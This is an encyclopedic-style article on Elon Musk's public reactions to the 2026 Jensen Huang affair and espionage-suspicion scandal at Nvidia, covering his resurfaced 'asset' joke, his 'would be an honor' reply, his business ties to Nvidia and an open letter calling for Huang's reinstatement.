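# Elon Musk's public reactions to the Jensen Huang scandal

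## The Nvidia scandal up to Huang's resignation

In November 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife. Newspapers had already reported that US officials suspected a woman close to him, the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang (no relation), of working for Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. On 23 November Nvidia (2026) announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him, as President Donald Trump had pushed it to do. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and controls the social network X, where he posts, publicly backed Huang throughout.

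Huang co-founded Nvidia 33 years ago and had led it ever since. Its best-known product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that carries out thousands of small calculations at once. Video games need this to draw moving images, and they were Nvidia's main market until the AI boom. Training and running an AI model uses much the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale, so an AI company without enough of these chips has to build smaller models or wait. Rival chips exist, but much of the industry has built its software and data centres around Nvidia's. In *Jensen Huang is out at Nvidia*, written for Fortune, Lin (2026) retold a story from Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, about a dinner at which he and Musk were "begging Jensen for GPUs". In March 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX AI and Tesla expected to keep buying Nvidia's chips at scale, so he was Huang's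 customer as well as his friend when the scandal broke.

### The reports before the admission

The New York Times linked Jensen Huang to Alice Huang in October 2025, according to bdnews24's *US Justice Department has not concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy* (2026), a Reuters story. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company that buys Nvidia's chips and rents out their computing power. Megaspeed was also an official Nvidia cloud partner, which gave it priority access to chips.

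On 29 October 2026 the same newspaper made much more serious allegations. According to ChinaTechNews' summary, *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), it reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset who sent information to Beijing, and that their surveillance of her had revealed a close relationship with Jensen Huang. It also reported that officials had briefed Trump, who chose not to act. An intelligence asset is a person whom a spy service uses as a source, sometimes without the person's knowledge. The term therefore claims less than "spy", a distinction missing from much of the later coverage.

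Nvidia said at the time that Jensen Huang's contact with Alice Huang had been ordinary business, according to Free Press Journal's *Alice Huang, Close Friend Of Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2026). TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the Republican leaders of three House committees still asked him to explain his dealings with her.

### From the apology to the resignation

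Huang (2026) apologised to his family and Nvidia's staff in *A Message to Our Company* on Sunday 8 November. "I was unfaithful to my wife," he wrote, adding that there was no excuse for it. He did not name Alice Huang or describe any relationship. He wrote that the board had opened an investigation into the "national security concerns raised in news reports", and that he supported it and would cooperate.

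Huang's admission was narrower than some accounts of it. A day later, Scribner (2026), in *What we know about the mystery woman*, reported in Axios that Huang had admitted in the email to "a romantic relationship with a suspected Chinese spy". He had admitted only to infidelity. News organisations, including Reuters and Fortune, not Huang, identified Alice Huang as the woman in the affair.

The board published its own statement on the same Sunday. It announced an independent investigation in response to reports that foreign intelligence had targeted Huang. Directors from outside the management would oversee the work, with the help of outside lawyers. They said they had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, and that they had confidence in Huang and his leadership team. The investigation had not yet begun, so the statement about secrets was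 the board's starting position rather than a finding. Two days later Nvidia named the investigators: Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

The board's support did not last the week. On Wednesday 11 November, the New York Times reported that Huang had also had an extramarital relationship with an Nvidia executive who reported directly to him. The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that the board was preparing to oust him, and Lin recounted that the directors reportedly met later that day to decide his future. Unlike the earlier reports, the new one had no connection with China. A relationship between a chief executive and a direct subordinate concerns the board even when it is consensual, because the chief executive has a say in the subordinate's pay and promotion.

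On Thursday 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. Harvey Jones, a longtime director and former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair.

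Nvidia gave no reason for the departure. It thanked Huang for his "immeasurable contributions" but included no quotation from him, as Martin (2026) noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* for the trade publication CRN. The timing suggests that the report about the subordinate was a major factor, since the directors had declared their confidence on Sunday, when the spying suspicions were already public. But the directors may have learned things during the week that they have not published.

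Another report followed within hours. Citing two people familiar with the matter, Reuters reported that Huang had had an intimate relationship with a second Nvidia employee. Neither he nor the company had confirmed it when Lin wrote the next day. Huang came closest to the subject three weeks later, in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. There Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, conceded that "my affairs brought turmoil to the company" and that he had fallen short of the standards Nvidia expects of everyone. The plural admits to more than one relationship. He did not give a number or say with whom.

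### What officials suspect of Alice Huang

Little is known about her for certain. She is a Chinese citizen, also known as Huang Le, with a reported background in journalism and finance. The news agency AFP found an online profile that listed jobs at the bank HSBC and at two Chinese broadcasters, but could not verify it.

The suspicion comes from the New York Times, which, according to Scribner, reported that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, had recruited her to seek information about Huang and influence how he felt about selling AI chips to Chinese firms. It remained unclear what she had passed to Beijing, or whether she had obtained anything from him.

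Some outlets stated the claim much more firmly. TechSpot wrote in a headline that US officials "say" she "was a spy for Beijing". Tom's Hardware's *US intelligence believes Jensen Huang had romantic relationship with Chinese spy* called the affair a "honeypot operation", meaning that a spy service had used seduction to reach its target. Martin's phrase, "reportedly believed by U.S. officials to be a Chinese spy", fits the evidence better because it presents the claim as a reported belief.

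Named officials have been more careful. On the day Huang resigned, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion on whether Alice Huang was a Chinese spy, and that "of course" the FBI was looking into the reports. In an interview released the same day, Trump said he did not know whether anyone had determined it yet. On 5 December, CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke publicly about the case for the first time, according to The Next Web's *DOJ is investigating Alice Huang as a possible foreign agent, CBS reports* (2026). He described how several agencies had tracked her, but when asked about her links to the Ministry of State Security, he replied that "any Chinese national is subject to Chinese law", which requires people to share information with the state. Because this applies to every Chinese citizen, it is not evidence that she had such links.

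CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* (2026), published on 6 December, cited people familiar with the matter who said the FBI is examining whether Alice Huang broke either of two laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act generally requires people who act for foreign interests in the United States to register with the government. Section 951 of the federal criminal code bars anyone from acting in the country as a foreign government's agent without telling the authorities. Prosecutors have not charged her.

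If both reports are accurate, intelligence officials have "concluded" something on which the Justice Department has no conclusion. This is possible because an intelligence assessment is a judgement of what is likely, and it may rest on intercepted messages that nobody will read out in court. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has said that US agencies picked up communications involving Alice Huang under Section 702, a surveillance power aimed at foreigners abroad. A prosecutor has to prove specific conduct beyond reasonable doubt, and under these two laws the conduct must be connected to the United States. Alice Huang worked in Singapore, so she might have passed information to Beijing, as the Times report said, without committing either crime.

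China rejects the whole account, and its foreign ministry has called the claims that Alice Huang acted as a foreign agent "baseless". Reuters could not reach her for comment. Singapore's home affairs ministry said on 12 November that she had left the country in February and that it had barred her from returning after an investigation into possible offences. The ministry said the investigation did not concern espionage.

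The public suspicion is that Jensen Huang was a target, and US officials have not publicly accused him of helping China. He told the Senate committee that he never gave Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information and did not believe at the time that she was an asset or a spy. He also said the government had never given him a defensive briefing about her, a warning that security officials give to people whom a foreign service may be approaching. Blanche has said prosecutors have no evidence to charge Jensen Huang or anyone else at Nvidia, according to Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026).

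Unnamed sources told Reuters that the Justice Department never formally investigated Huang before his return (*US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement*, 2026). Blanche relied instead on existing investigations of two Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer. These had found no evidence that Huang knowingly transferred sensitive technology to China or acted as its agent. But they targeted the customers, not Nvidia, which had supplied investigators with documents and interviews.

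### Megaspeed and the export controls

The affair with a business contact reached Congress because Nvidia sells advanced AI chips. US export controls either require a licence to supply these chips to China or forbid it outright, to deny China the technology to match or overtake the United States in AI. Chips can still reach China through diversion, in which Nvidia sells them to a buyer in Southeast Asia, for example, and that buyer or a later one ships them on to China. Chinese developers can also get round the rules without importing chips, by renting time on chips in foreign data centres and using them over the internet. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, named both routes when he opened the hearing on 3 December, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

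Megaspeed began as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese video game developer. It took its present name in March 2023, when Alice Huang became managing director and her own company became sole owner. It joined Nvidia's partner programme that year and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips, Scribner reported, citing Bloomberg. Another company bought Megaspeed in November 2023, and Alice Huang resigned soon after. Employees told the Wall Street Journal that she kept running the business, and Megaspeed dates her departure to August 2025. None of this proves that Megaspeed diverted chips. Tom's Hardware mentioned an accusation that it had smuggled $2 billion in AI chips, but the company denies any wrongdoing. The export-control investigation is separate from the FBI's inquiry into Alice Huang.

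Huang's influence in Washington made the matter even more delicate. He had successfully lobbied the Trump administration to loosen restrictions on chip sales to China, and had negotiated a deal that gives the government a 25 percent share of certain sales there. If Chinese intelligence did want to shape his views, it could have benefited from his influence on US policy without obtaining any trade secrets. But his lobbying can't show that somebody had influenced him, because Nvidia makes money by selling chips and he had every commercial reason to want the Chinese market before he met anyone from Megaspeed.

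Senators of both parties separated Huang's private conduct from the question of national security. Scott told Huang, "Your moral failings are your own," but said that national security was the committee's business. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with" but about how he had put security at risk for profit. No investigation has established that he did so.

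The most awkward evidence on that point came from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. House investigators asked him whether Huang had wanted him to approach the US government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also said he believed that Huang had withheld information from him. Committee Republicans chose these excerpts, and Teter's answer did not confirm that Huang had wanted the favour. In his own interview, Huang did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why the sales had stopped, according to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate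 that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", but he did not say outright that it hadn't.

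## Musk's 2025 joke about spies and why it came back

On 23 October 2025, more than a year before Jensen Huang's admission, Musk posted "If she's a 10, you're an asset" on X. He was joking about a British newspaper's report on spies in Silicon Valley and did not mention Huang. When the scandal broke, internet users found the post and applied it to Huang, but it is not evidence of what Musk thinks of the affair.

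### What the joke means

A "10" is the top score on the informal scale people use to rate looks. "Asset" is a compliment in everyday English, meaning someone worth having, but in intelligence work it means a source. The man in the joke thinks a beautiful woman wants him because he is a catch, when she wants what he knows. NDTV's *Elon Musk's "If She's A 10" Remark On "Silicon Valley Sex Warfare* described the line as a reference to "the latest meme", so Musk may have borrowed or adapted it.

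An intelligence officer works for a spy service, and a target is someone the service wants to reach. A target becomes an asset only when the service starts to get something out of him, such as a document or a favour. A man who talks about work to his girlfriend can be an asset for years while believing that he is just in a relationship. In the joke, the man counts as an asset as soon as the woman is interested in him, though at that point he would only be a target.

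People disagreed from the start about how seriously to take the post. Kharade (2025), in *'If She’s A 10, You’re An Asset'*, treated it as an example of Musk's "trademark humour" and reported that it drew millions of views within hours. Many users replied with jokes, while others pointed out that the underlying report was serious. Loktej's *Elon Musk warns of Chinese and Russian honey traps targeting Silicon Valley*, published the next day, presented the post as a warning about honey traps, another name for honeypot operations, and misquoted it as "a 10 out of 10". Musk may have meant it as both a joke and a warning, but he wrote it as a joke and gave no advice.

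### The newspaper report Musk was answering

Musk was captioning a screenshot of a headline from The Times of London, "Female spies are waging 'sex warfare' to steal Silicon Valley secrets". The Times of London is a different newspaper from the New York Times, which published the allegations about Alice Huang.

According to NDTV's summary, the London paper reported that China and Russia were sending attractive women to seduce technology workers, and that some of the women married their targets and had children with them. It also reported that China was running startup competitions in the United States to steal business ideas. It cited a US House committee's count of more than 60 cases of Chinese spying in four years, which a former intelligence officer thought was probably far too low.

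The headline greatly overstated the evidence for the seduction claims. The main named source was James Mulvenon, chief intelligence officer at Pamir Consulting, which advises American companies on the risks of dealing with China. NDTV wrote that women working as spies had recently targeted him, but the experiences that Wilkins quoted from the report in *If You're a Tech Worker With an Attractive Girlfriend, We Have Extremely* were more modest. Mulvenon had been getting many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from what he called "the same type of attractive young Chinese woman". Two Chinese women had also tried to get into a business conference in Virginia without credentials, although they had all the information about the event, and the organisers turned them away. The women may well have been trying to spy, but nobody was seduced, and Mulvenon's account does not establish who had sent them.

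The most dramatic story was about a Russian woman who met an American colleague at an aerospace company and married him. The source who told it claimed that marrying a target and spying on him for life was "so prevalent", but one marriage isn't enough to show that. Neither NDTV nor Wilkins mentions a criminal charge in the case or any document she passed on.

The figure of 60 cases is also of little help, because it covers Chinese spying in general and does not show how many cases involved seduction. Jeff Stoff, a former China analyst for the US government whom the paper also quoted, complained that there was too little oversight of startups, universities and research projects funded by the Defense Department. Much of the better-attributed material in the report was therefore about ordinary economic espionage, although the headline mentioned sex.

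Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism in the same week, was sceptical of the sources' accusations and found it hard to tell which rested on facts and which were hunches. He traced the popular image of the seductress spy to Cold War propaganda and James Bond. His one well-documented example was the American anti-Communist Joseph Alsop, whom the Soviet authorities blackmailed after a seduction in Moscow, but Wilkins wrote that it remains unclear whether the seduction was part of the plot. He quoted Amanda Ohlke of the International Spy Museum as saying that there is no official data on honey traps. Without such data, nobody can say how often an attractive new partner turns out to be a spy.

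Alia Roza, who describes herself as a former Russian spy, told the New York Post that Chinese and Russian services seduce Silicon Valley specialists, according to Euromaidan Press' *Former spy reveals how Chinese, Russian agents seduce Silicon Valley specialists*. She said their isolated and stressful lives make them vulnerable. Her account may be true, but it is one person's description of her own former work.

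Honey traps do happen, though. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2013) describes the arrest in March 2013 of Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old American defence contractor and army reserve officer with a top secret clearance. He had been dating a 27-year-old Chinese woman he had met at a defence conference, and prosecutors charged him with espionage over classified information he had allegedly given her. The case fits Musk's joke far better than anything in the London report, because it involves a named man with access to secrets who was accused of handing over particular material. StrategyPage adds that honey traps usually work through blackmail, with the victim spying to avoid a sex scandal, whereas the London report describes lifelong marriages.

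### How the joke came back

Huang apologised on Sunday 8 November 2026. By the next morning in India, the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy was reporting that Musk's old remark had gone viral again. Andhrajyothy's *ఎన్విడియా వివాదం* (2026) explained both halves of the pun, because the Telugu word it used for "asset" ordinarily means property. It interpreted the joke as a satirical warning that a man who knows important technical secrets should ask himself why an attractive woman is so interested in him. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'If She's a 10, You're an Asset' Post Resurfaces* (2026) followed just after midnight on 10 November.

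In Taiwan the same evening, *黃仁勳小三疑中國間諜！網翻馬斯克1年前「神預言」* (三立新聞網, 2026), from the broadcaster SET, reported that users were calling the post a "divine prophecy" and flocking to it to comment on how accurate Musk had been. A minute later, the news site NOWnews published a similar story, *黃仁勳中美人計？* (沈, 2026), which combined the old post with a video of Musk playing the triangle alone that had users joking that he had the perfect constitution for resisting spies.

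The post suited the moment because it was short, was about Silicon Valley and Chinese spies, and contained the word "asset", which newspapers were now using about Alice Huang. It also arrived amid a much larger wave of jokes. *Nvidia CEO's Affair With Alleged Chinese Spy Is The Internet's Newest Meme* (Couto and Nag, 2026) collected 20 of them on 10 November, and a day later *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Situation-Chip is Meme Gold* (Lee, 2026) called the scandal "the meme of the season". Many of the people joking treated the suspicion as fact. One user quoted by Couto and Nag wrote of "known agents from China in a honey trap scheme", although no authority had publicly established that either the agents or the scheme existed.

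It is not clear who first revived the joke. Andhrajyothy names nobody, and the Taiwanese stories credit internet users in general. None of this coverage indicates that Musk reposted the joke or commented on it in November 2026. In *Jensen Huang Has Been Sacked by Nvidia*, Landymore (2026) went through Musk's reactions for Futurism on 12 November and described two posts, both friendly to Huang. Musk posts so often that a brief reply could have escaped notice, but for now other people seem to have revived the joke.

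On 9 November, the day Andhrajyothy reported that the joke had resurfaced, the Russian state news agency РИА Новости also covered Musk's support for Huang in *Маск поддержал главу Nvidia на фоне скандала с китайской разведкой* (2026). Anyone who saw both the joke and this coverage that day could easily have mistaken the joke for another of his comments on the case.

Musk's October 2025 post made fun of a story already in print and didn't predict anything. The New York Times first linked Jensen Huang to Alice Huang that same month, so Musk could in principle have read about them before he wrote it. But he attached a different newspaper's story, and his caption didn't refer to Nvidia or to any particular man.

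The users who called Musk a prophet had picked out the post afterwards from years of his public remarks, where somebody was bound to find a line that seemed to fit. 三立新聞網's *黃仁勳爆外遇！馬斯克「性愛愚蠢論」舊片翻紅* (2026) describes a 2019 interview that resurfaced at the same time, in which Musk said it was rather silly to have sex for any purpose other than having children. Some users joked that Huang would have stayed faithful if he had listened to Musk. Others thought this was easy for Musk to say after he had enjoyed himself.

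### Whether the joke fits Huang

The joke's premise is that the woman works for a spy service and has used the man. In Huang's case, the first part is a suspicion, and nobody has publicly established the second.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "asset". In Musk's joke the asset is the man, whereas the New York Times reported that officials had concluded Alice Huang was the asset and Jensen Huang was her target. SET's article reversed Musk's meaning when it summarised his post as a hint that the perfect partner might be an intelligence asset, which makes the joke sound like a description of the reports about Alice Huang.

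Jensen Huang could have been an asset as well without knowing it. Trump told reporters on 9 November that he had asked Huang whether he knew Alice Huang was a spy, and that Huang had answered, "I had no idea she was a spy". Whether he was an asset depends on whether Chinese intelligence got anything through him, which the public evidence does not establish. *The Jensen Huang Scandal Is Getting Worse at the Exact Moment* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a later New York Times report that a Ministry of State Security officer was in touch with Alice Huang from early 2025 into the autumn of 2026. If the report is true, it strengthens the suspicion about her. But Tangermann concedes that nobody knows what information she gathered, and he goes no further than calling Jensen Huang a "possibly compromised target".

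The joke also assumes that the man has little to offer a beautiful woman except his secrets. That may be true of the lonely engineer in the London report, but it hardly describes a billionaire who decides who gets the world's most sought-after chips. As an executive at Megaspeed, Alice Huang had an ordinary business reason to know him. This doesn't clear her, but it means her interest in him can be explained without a spy service. Her looks, which the joke invites people to rate, are irrelevant.

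In 2025 Musk laughed at men who fall for spies, and in November 2026 he said it would be "an honor" to hire Huang, according to *Musk says it would be 'an honor' to hire Nvidia's embattled Jensen* (Betz, 2026). The remarks differ in tone but are easy to reconcile, because the joke is about gullibility and the support is about Huang's worth as the head of a company. A post by the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire, which Musk endorsed in the same month, combined the two judgements. According to Prokerala's *Elon Musk says it would be 'an honour' to hire Nvidia CEO*, Maguire wrote that Huang had done something "incredibly dumb" that was bad for America, probably without malice, but that he was irreplaceable. Even someone who thought Musk's joke described Huang perfectly could have agreed with Maguire, because the man in the joke is a dupe rather than a traitor.

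Musk's post is harder to reconcile with wanting the executive at SpaceX for those who, like Loktej, read it as a serious security warning. If seduction by foreign spies is a grave danger to technology companies, someone whom Chinese intelligence may have targeted is an odd choice for SpaceX, which launches satellites for the US military. But even a serious warning about how to avoid honey traps doesn't settle whether someone who may have fallen for one should keep his job or get a new one. That depends on what he gave away and how hard he would be to replace.

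## Musk's reply that hiring Huang would be an honor

Musk's best-known comment on the scandal is his reply on X, "That would be an honor". He posted it on Wednesday 11 November 2026, after a financial blog asked him to hire Jensen Huang. Huang was still chief executive of Nvidia but had only hours left in the job. Some journalists wrongly reported the reply as a job offer. Musk had already backed Huang earlier that week.

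### The endorsement three days earlier

On Sunday 8 November, the day Huang apologised, Musk replied to a five-point post about him by Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Maguire called Huang "one of the greatest entrepreneurs of this generation", but also called his behaviour "incredibly dumb" and bad for America. He concluded that "two mistakes don't make a right" and that Huang was "irreplaceable for America's AI leadership". Musk answered "I agree," according to IANS's *Elon Musk, Bill Ackman back NVIDIA chief Huang amid controversy* (2026).

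The first of the two mistakes Maguire refers to is Huang's conduct, and the second is presumably getting rid of him. Nvidia's board was still declaring its confidence in Huang that Sunday, so Maguire was arguing against a decision nobody had announced. He claimed that America would be worse off if Huang lost his job, not that Huang deserved to keep it. That is a good argument only if Huang is irreplaceable. Musk added no reasons of his own.

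It's unclear how much of the post Musk was agreeing with. Taken literally, "I agree" covers all five points, including the criticism, which would be a harsher judgement of Huang than anything Musk wrote in his own words that week. He more likely meant that he agreed with the conclusion. Much of the coverage left out the criticism. Landymore, for example, quoted only the two compliments. IANS included it, but its opening sentence says that Musk and the investor Bill Ackman both urged people to support Huang and his family, when only Ackman wrote that.

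Musk posted his endorsement at 6:50 pm New York time on Sunday 8 November, according to the timestamp encoded in the ID number of the post, which Landymore linked. Some outlets date it to Monday 9 November because they were working in Indian or Australian time. The New York Times did not report Huang's relationship with a direct subordinate until Wednesday, so when Musk agreed that Huang was irreplaceable, the public knew about an admitted infidelity and a suspected Chinese intelligence operation, but not about any relationship with an employee.

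### The exchange with ZeroHedge

By Wednesday evening Huang's position was much worse, as the report about the subordinate had appeared and the Wall Street Journal had reported that the board was preparing to oust him. At 6:22 pm New York time, going by the post's number, the financial blog ZeroHedge wrote on X, "Elon please hire Jensen." Musk replied at 8:22 pm. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation the next morning.

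Musk was therefore responding to a hypothetical. Singh (2026) called the reply "a generous thing to say while Huang still had a job" in *Jensen Huang is Available. Still Interested, Elon?*, a satirical column for the Indian magazine Open.

Musk did not name a role or a company, and he didn't say whether he and Huang had discussed working together, as Lin pointed out. He runs several companies, so even if he was serious, it was unclear where Huang would work. International Business Times' *Will Jensen Huang Join Elon Musk?* (2026) called the reply "an expression of support, not an offer" and found no indication, after the resignation, that the two men had discussed any arrangement. Huang had not said what he would do next.

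When an interviewer later asked Musk whether he would hire Huang, Musk replied, "Well, of course. But who wouldn't?", and added that Huang wasn't looking for a job, according to Open Magazine's *Elon Musk Compares Jensen Huang to Michael Jordan* (2026). That answer makes it even less likely that the November exchange was part of a real negotiation.

Musk risked little by replying, since nobody could hold him to what he said. Still, he could have ignored ZeroHedge and risked nothing. Instead he sided with Huang in public on the evening when directors were reportedly deciding Huang's future, which is decent evidence that he did not think the scandal had made Huang someone to avoid. The reply is poor evidence of his views on chief executives who have relationships with their staff, because he didn't mention the subject and may not have read that day's report before he replied.

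### How journalists reported it

Most headlines reported the reply accurately. Business Standard ran Bloomberg's story under a headline that kept to Musk's words, *Elon Musk says it would be an honor to hire Nvidia's Jensen* (2026), as did Deccan Chronicle, which also embedded the reply in *Elon Musk Says It Would Be an Honor to Hire Nvidia’s Jensen* (2026). Betz did much the same for Fox Business. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Hiring NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Would Be an Honor* (2026) stated that Musk had neither identified a position nor announced a job offer.

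Futurism's headline over Landymore's article, "Elon Musk Says He'll Hire Him", was the clearest misreading, because it changed "would" to "will" and so turned a compliment into a promise. Landymore quoted both posts correctly in the article, but also wrote that Musk had said he would embrace Huang at one of his companies "with open arms". The headline also described Huang as "sacked", although Nvidia had announced a resignation. Landymore's wording in the article, "in effect sacked", is more defensible.

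Lin's article for Fortune makes a smaller error. Its first sentence says that Musk "said he wanted to hire" Huang, but Musk said that hiring him would be an honor, which people also say about things they never expect to do. The article is otherwise careful. Its headline is accurate, and it later lists everything Musk left unspecified.

The Bloomberg story that Business Standard carried had an accurate headline about Musk but overstated Huang's admission, much as Axios had, by describing it as an admission of "an affair with an alleged spy".

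International Business Times instead raised the possibility of Musk hiring Huang as a question in its headline. The article corrects the speculation this encourages by explaining that there was no known offer.

### The speculation about Terafab and Tesla's chips

Since Musk had not named a job, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says it ‘would be an honor’ to hire ousted Nvidia* listed three possible projects in its headline: SpaceX's planned manufacture of GPUs, Terafab, and Tesla's AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations. The list was the outlet's guess, and neither Musk nor Huang had mentioned any of these projects in connection with a job.

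Terafab is a chip factory complex that Tesla and SpaceX are planning. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) described its purpose as securing enough computing power for Tesla, SpaceX and Musk's AI company xAI. In October 2026 Musk confirmed that he was discussing it with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Intel was the only other named partner and that the factory was to supply only Musk's own companies. Estimates of its size vary widely. Yu's August headline called it a $16.8 billion bet, while a June headline over *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026) called it a $55 billion project.

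By 12 November, the idea of Huang working at Terafab was common enough that people were arguing it was too modest. Alex (2026), in *Elon Musk Should Recruit Jensen Huang to Help Run Tesla's AI Future*, an opinion piece for Creative Loafing Charlotte, urged Tesla to give him responsibilities beyond Terafab.

Huang's experience only partly suits Terafab. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies, above all TSMC, to manufacture them, so Huang has spent three decades as a customer of chip factories without running one. He could still have been useful there, because he knows the suppliers and what a chip designer needs from a factory. But Terafab already had a foundry manager in Gary Jiang, who according to Zafar had spent 18 years at Intel running factories in Arizona. It was also unclear how much control Huang would have had. A month before the scandal's climax, Musk rejected rumours that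 TSMC would take Terafab over, and *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) summed up his position as wanting to run it "all by himself".

Working on Tesla's own chips would suit Huang's experience better. Tesla already designs some of its chips, and each one that works well is one fewer to buy from Nvidia. But Huang left Nvidia with a 3.6 percent stake that makes up most of his fortune, so he would be trying to take business from a company he partly owns. Singh joked about a similar conflict in his column, where he imagined handing Huang the chip bill and a red pen at a job interview and asking what Musk could stop buying from Nvidia.

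Some investors may have taken the idea seriously. SpaceX shares rose about 3 to 4 percent on Thursday 12 November, while Nvidia fell more than 8 percent and technology shares generally declined. International Business Times cited the financial site Investing.com's view that investors were weighing up an alliance between the two men, but one day's trading can't show why people bought SpaceX shares.

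### Musk's ties to Huang and Nvidia

Musk and Huang have known each other for at least a decade, and both went to China with Trump earlier in 2026, according to Business Standard. The dinner at which Musk and Larry Ellison "begged" for chips took place at Nobu in Palo Alto. Ellison said in September 2024 that they pleaded with Huang to take their money, and then to take more of it. He told the story for laughs, but the shortage was real. Even two of the richest men in the world could not buy as many GPUs as they wanted, so they had good reason to stay on good terms with Huang.

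Musk had also praised Huang in public several times in 2026, before there was a scandal to defend him from. Lin collected the posts:

- In March Musk called himself "a huge admirer of Nvidia and Jensen" and said that the company deserved its market value. This was the post in which he said that his companies expected to keep buying its chips.
- In May a user posted photographs of the two men taken ten years apart, with a caption about the importance of true friends. Musk reposted it with the word "True."
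- In October he wrote, "Old friends are the best friends. Jensen rocks." The post's number dates it to 15 October, two weeks before the New York Times published its allegations about Alice Huang.

Huang had been just as complimentary about Musk. In January 2025 he said Musk was "working on exactly the right things" in AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Later that year he called Musk "the ultimate GPU" because he thought Musk could juggle complex information the way Nvidia's chips do.

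Musk and Huang's friendship is hard to separate from their business dealings. Musk's March post was partly about purchases, and his October post accompanied a clip of Huang discussing their companies' joint work on computing infrastructure for space.

Musk's companies do a large amount of business with Nvidia. Tesla uses Nvidia's GPUs to train the AI models behind its self-driving and robotics projects, and Nvidia also supplies computing technology for Tesla's driver-assistance systems. xAI depends on Nvidia too. According to Nvidia, the original version of Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, ran on 100,000 Nvidia chips.

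Nvidia also invested in xAI's $20 billion funding round in January 2026, and SpaceX bought xAI the following month, according to Singh. That left Nvidia with about 122.8 million SpaceX shares, International Business Times reported. At the $143.84 price it quoted for the morning of 12 November, they were worth about $17.7 billion. So when Musk replied to ZeroHedge, Huang was running a crucial supplier to Musk's businesses that also owned shares in one of them.

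### Friendship or self-interest

Newspapers were reporting that Huang, an old friend of Musk's, was about to lose the company he had founded. When someone suggested hiring him, Musk may simply have been replying kindly, as a friend. That would make the reply more likely to be sincere but less useful as a professional assessment, because few people would say publicly that they'd rather not hire a friend.

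Musk's dependence on Nvidia gives him a different motive. Landymore suggested that wealthy technology figures were defending Huang "perhaps conscious" of how much they owed to his hardware and money. Musk's debt, at least, is well documented. A customer who needs a scarce product has reason to flatter the person who controls it and to want that person's company to stay stable. Both reasons would have encouraged Musk to endorse Maguire's post on Sunday, when Huang still had the board's backing.

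They explain Wednesday's reply less well. Huang was reportedly on his way out by then, and a customer who cared only about his supply of chips would have done better to say nothing and wait for the successor. Actually hiring Huang might have made things worse, since Nvidia's founder would have joined a customer that was trying to make its own chips. Friendship is a simpler explanation for Musk's warm remark, because Huang was losing his power to return the favour.

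But Huang wasn't losing all of it. He would still own a large part of Nvidia, he had influential defenders, and less than two weeks later he was back in charge. Musk couldn't have foreseen his return, but he could have guessed that Huang would remain worth knowing.

Musk may still be right about Huang despite his interest in Nvidia. He has spent years trying to get enough chips from the company, so he probably has a good idea of how much its chief executive matters. He is less well placed to judge the security risk, because being a customer gives him no information about what Alice Huang may have learned or passed on.

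## The open letter for Huang's return that Musk signed

On 13 November 2026, the day after Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation, Musk wrote on X, "A petition is underway to reinstate Jensen and I'm signing it too." He almost certainly meant "Stand with Jensen", an open letter on a website of the same name. Its anonymous organisers asked Nvidia's board to bring Huang back as chief executive while an independent investigation established the facts.

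### What the organisers asked for

According to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026), the organisers' main demand was that the board reinstate Huang during the investigation unless it could show that his departure was in Nvidia's best interests. TechRadar's *'Stand with Jensen' petition calling for return of Huang as Nvidia's CEO* left out the condition and described a request for immediate reinstatement.

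The organisers also wanted the board to disclose the investigation's scope, independence and expected timeline, let Huang respond before any final decision, and publicly explain its concerns and evidence. The board had already announced an investigation on 8 November. The request for an explanation mattered more, because Nvidia had given no reason for Huang's departure, and even people who were glad to see him go could have objected to that. One engineer left the company over the lack of transparency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang’s exit*.

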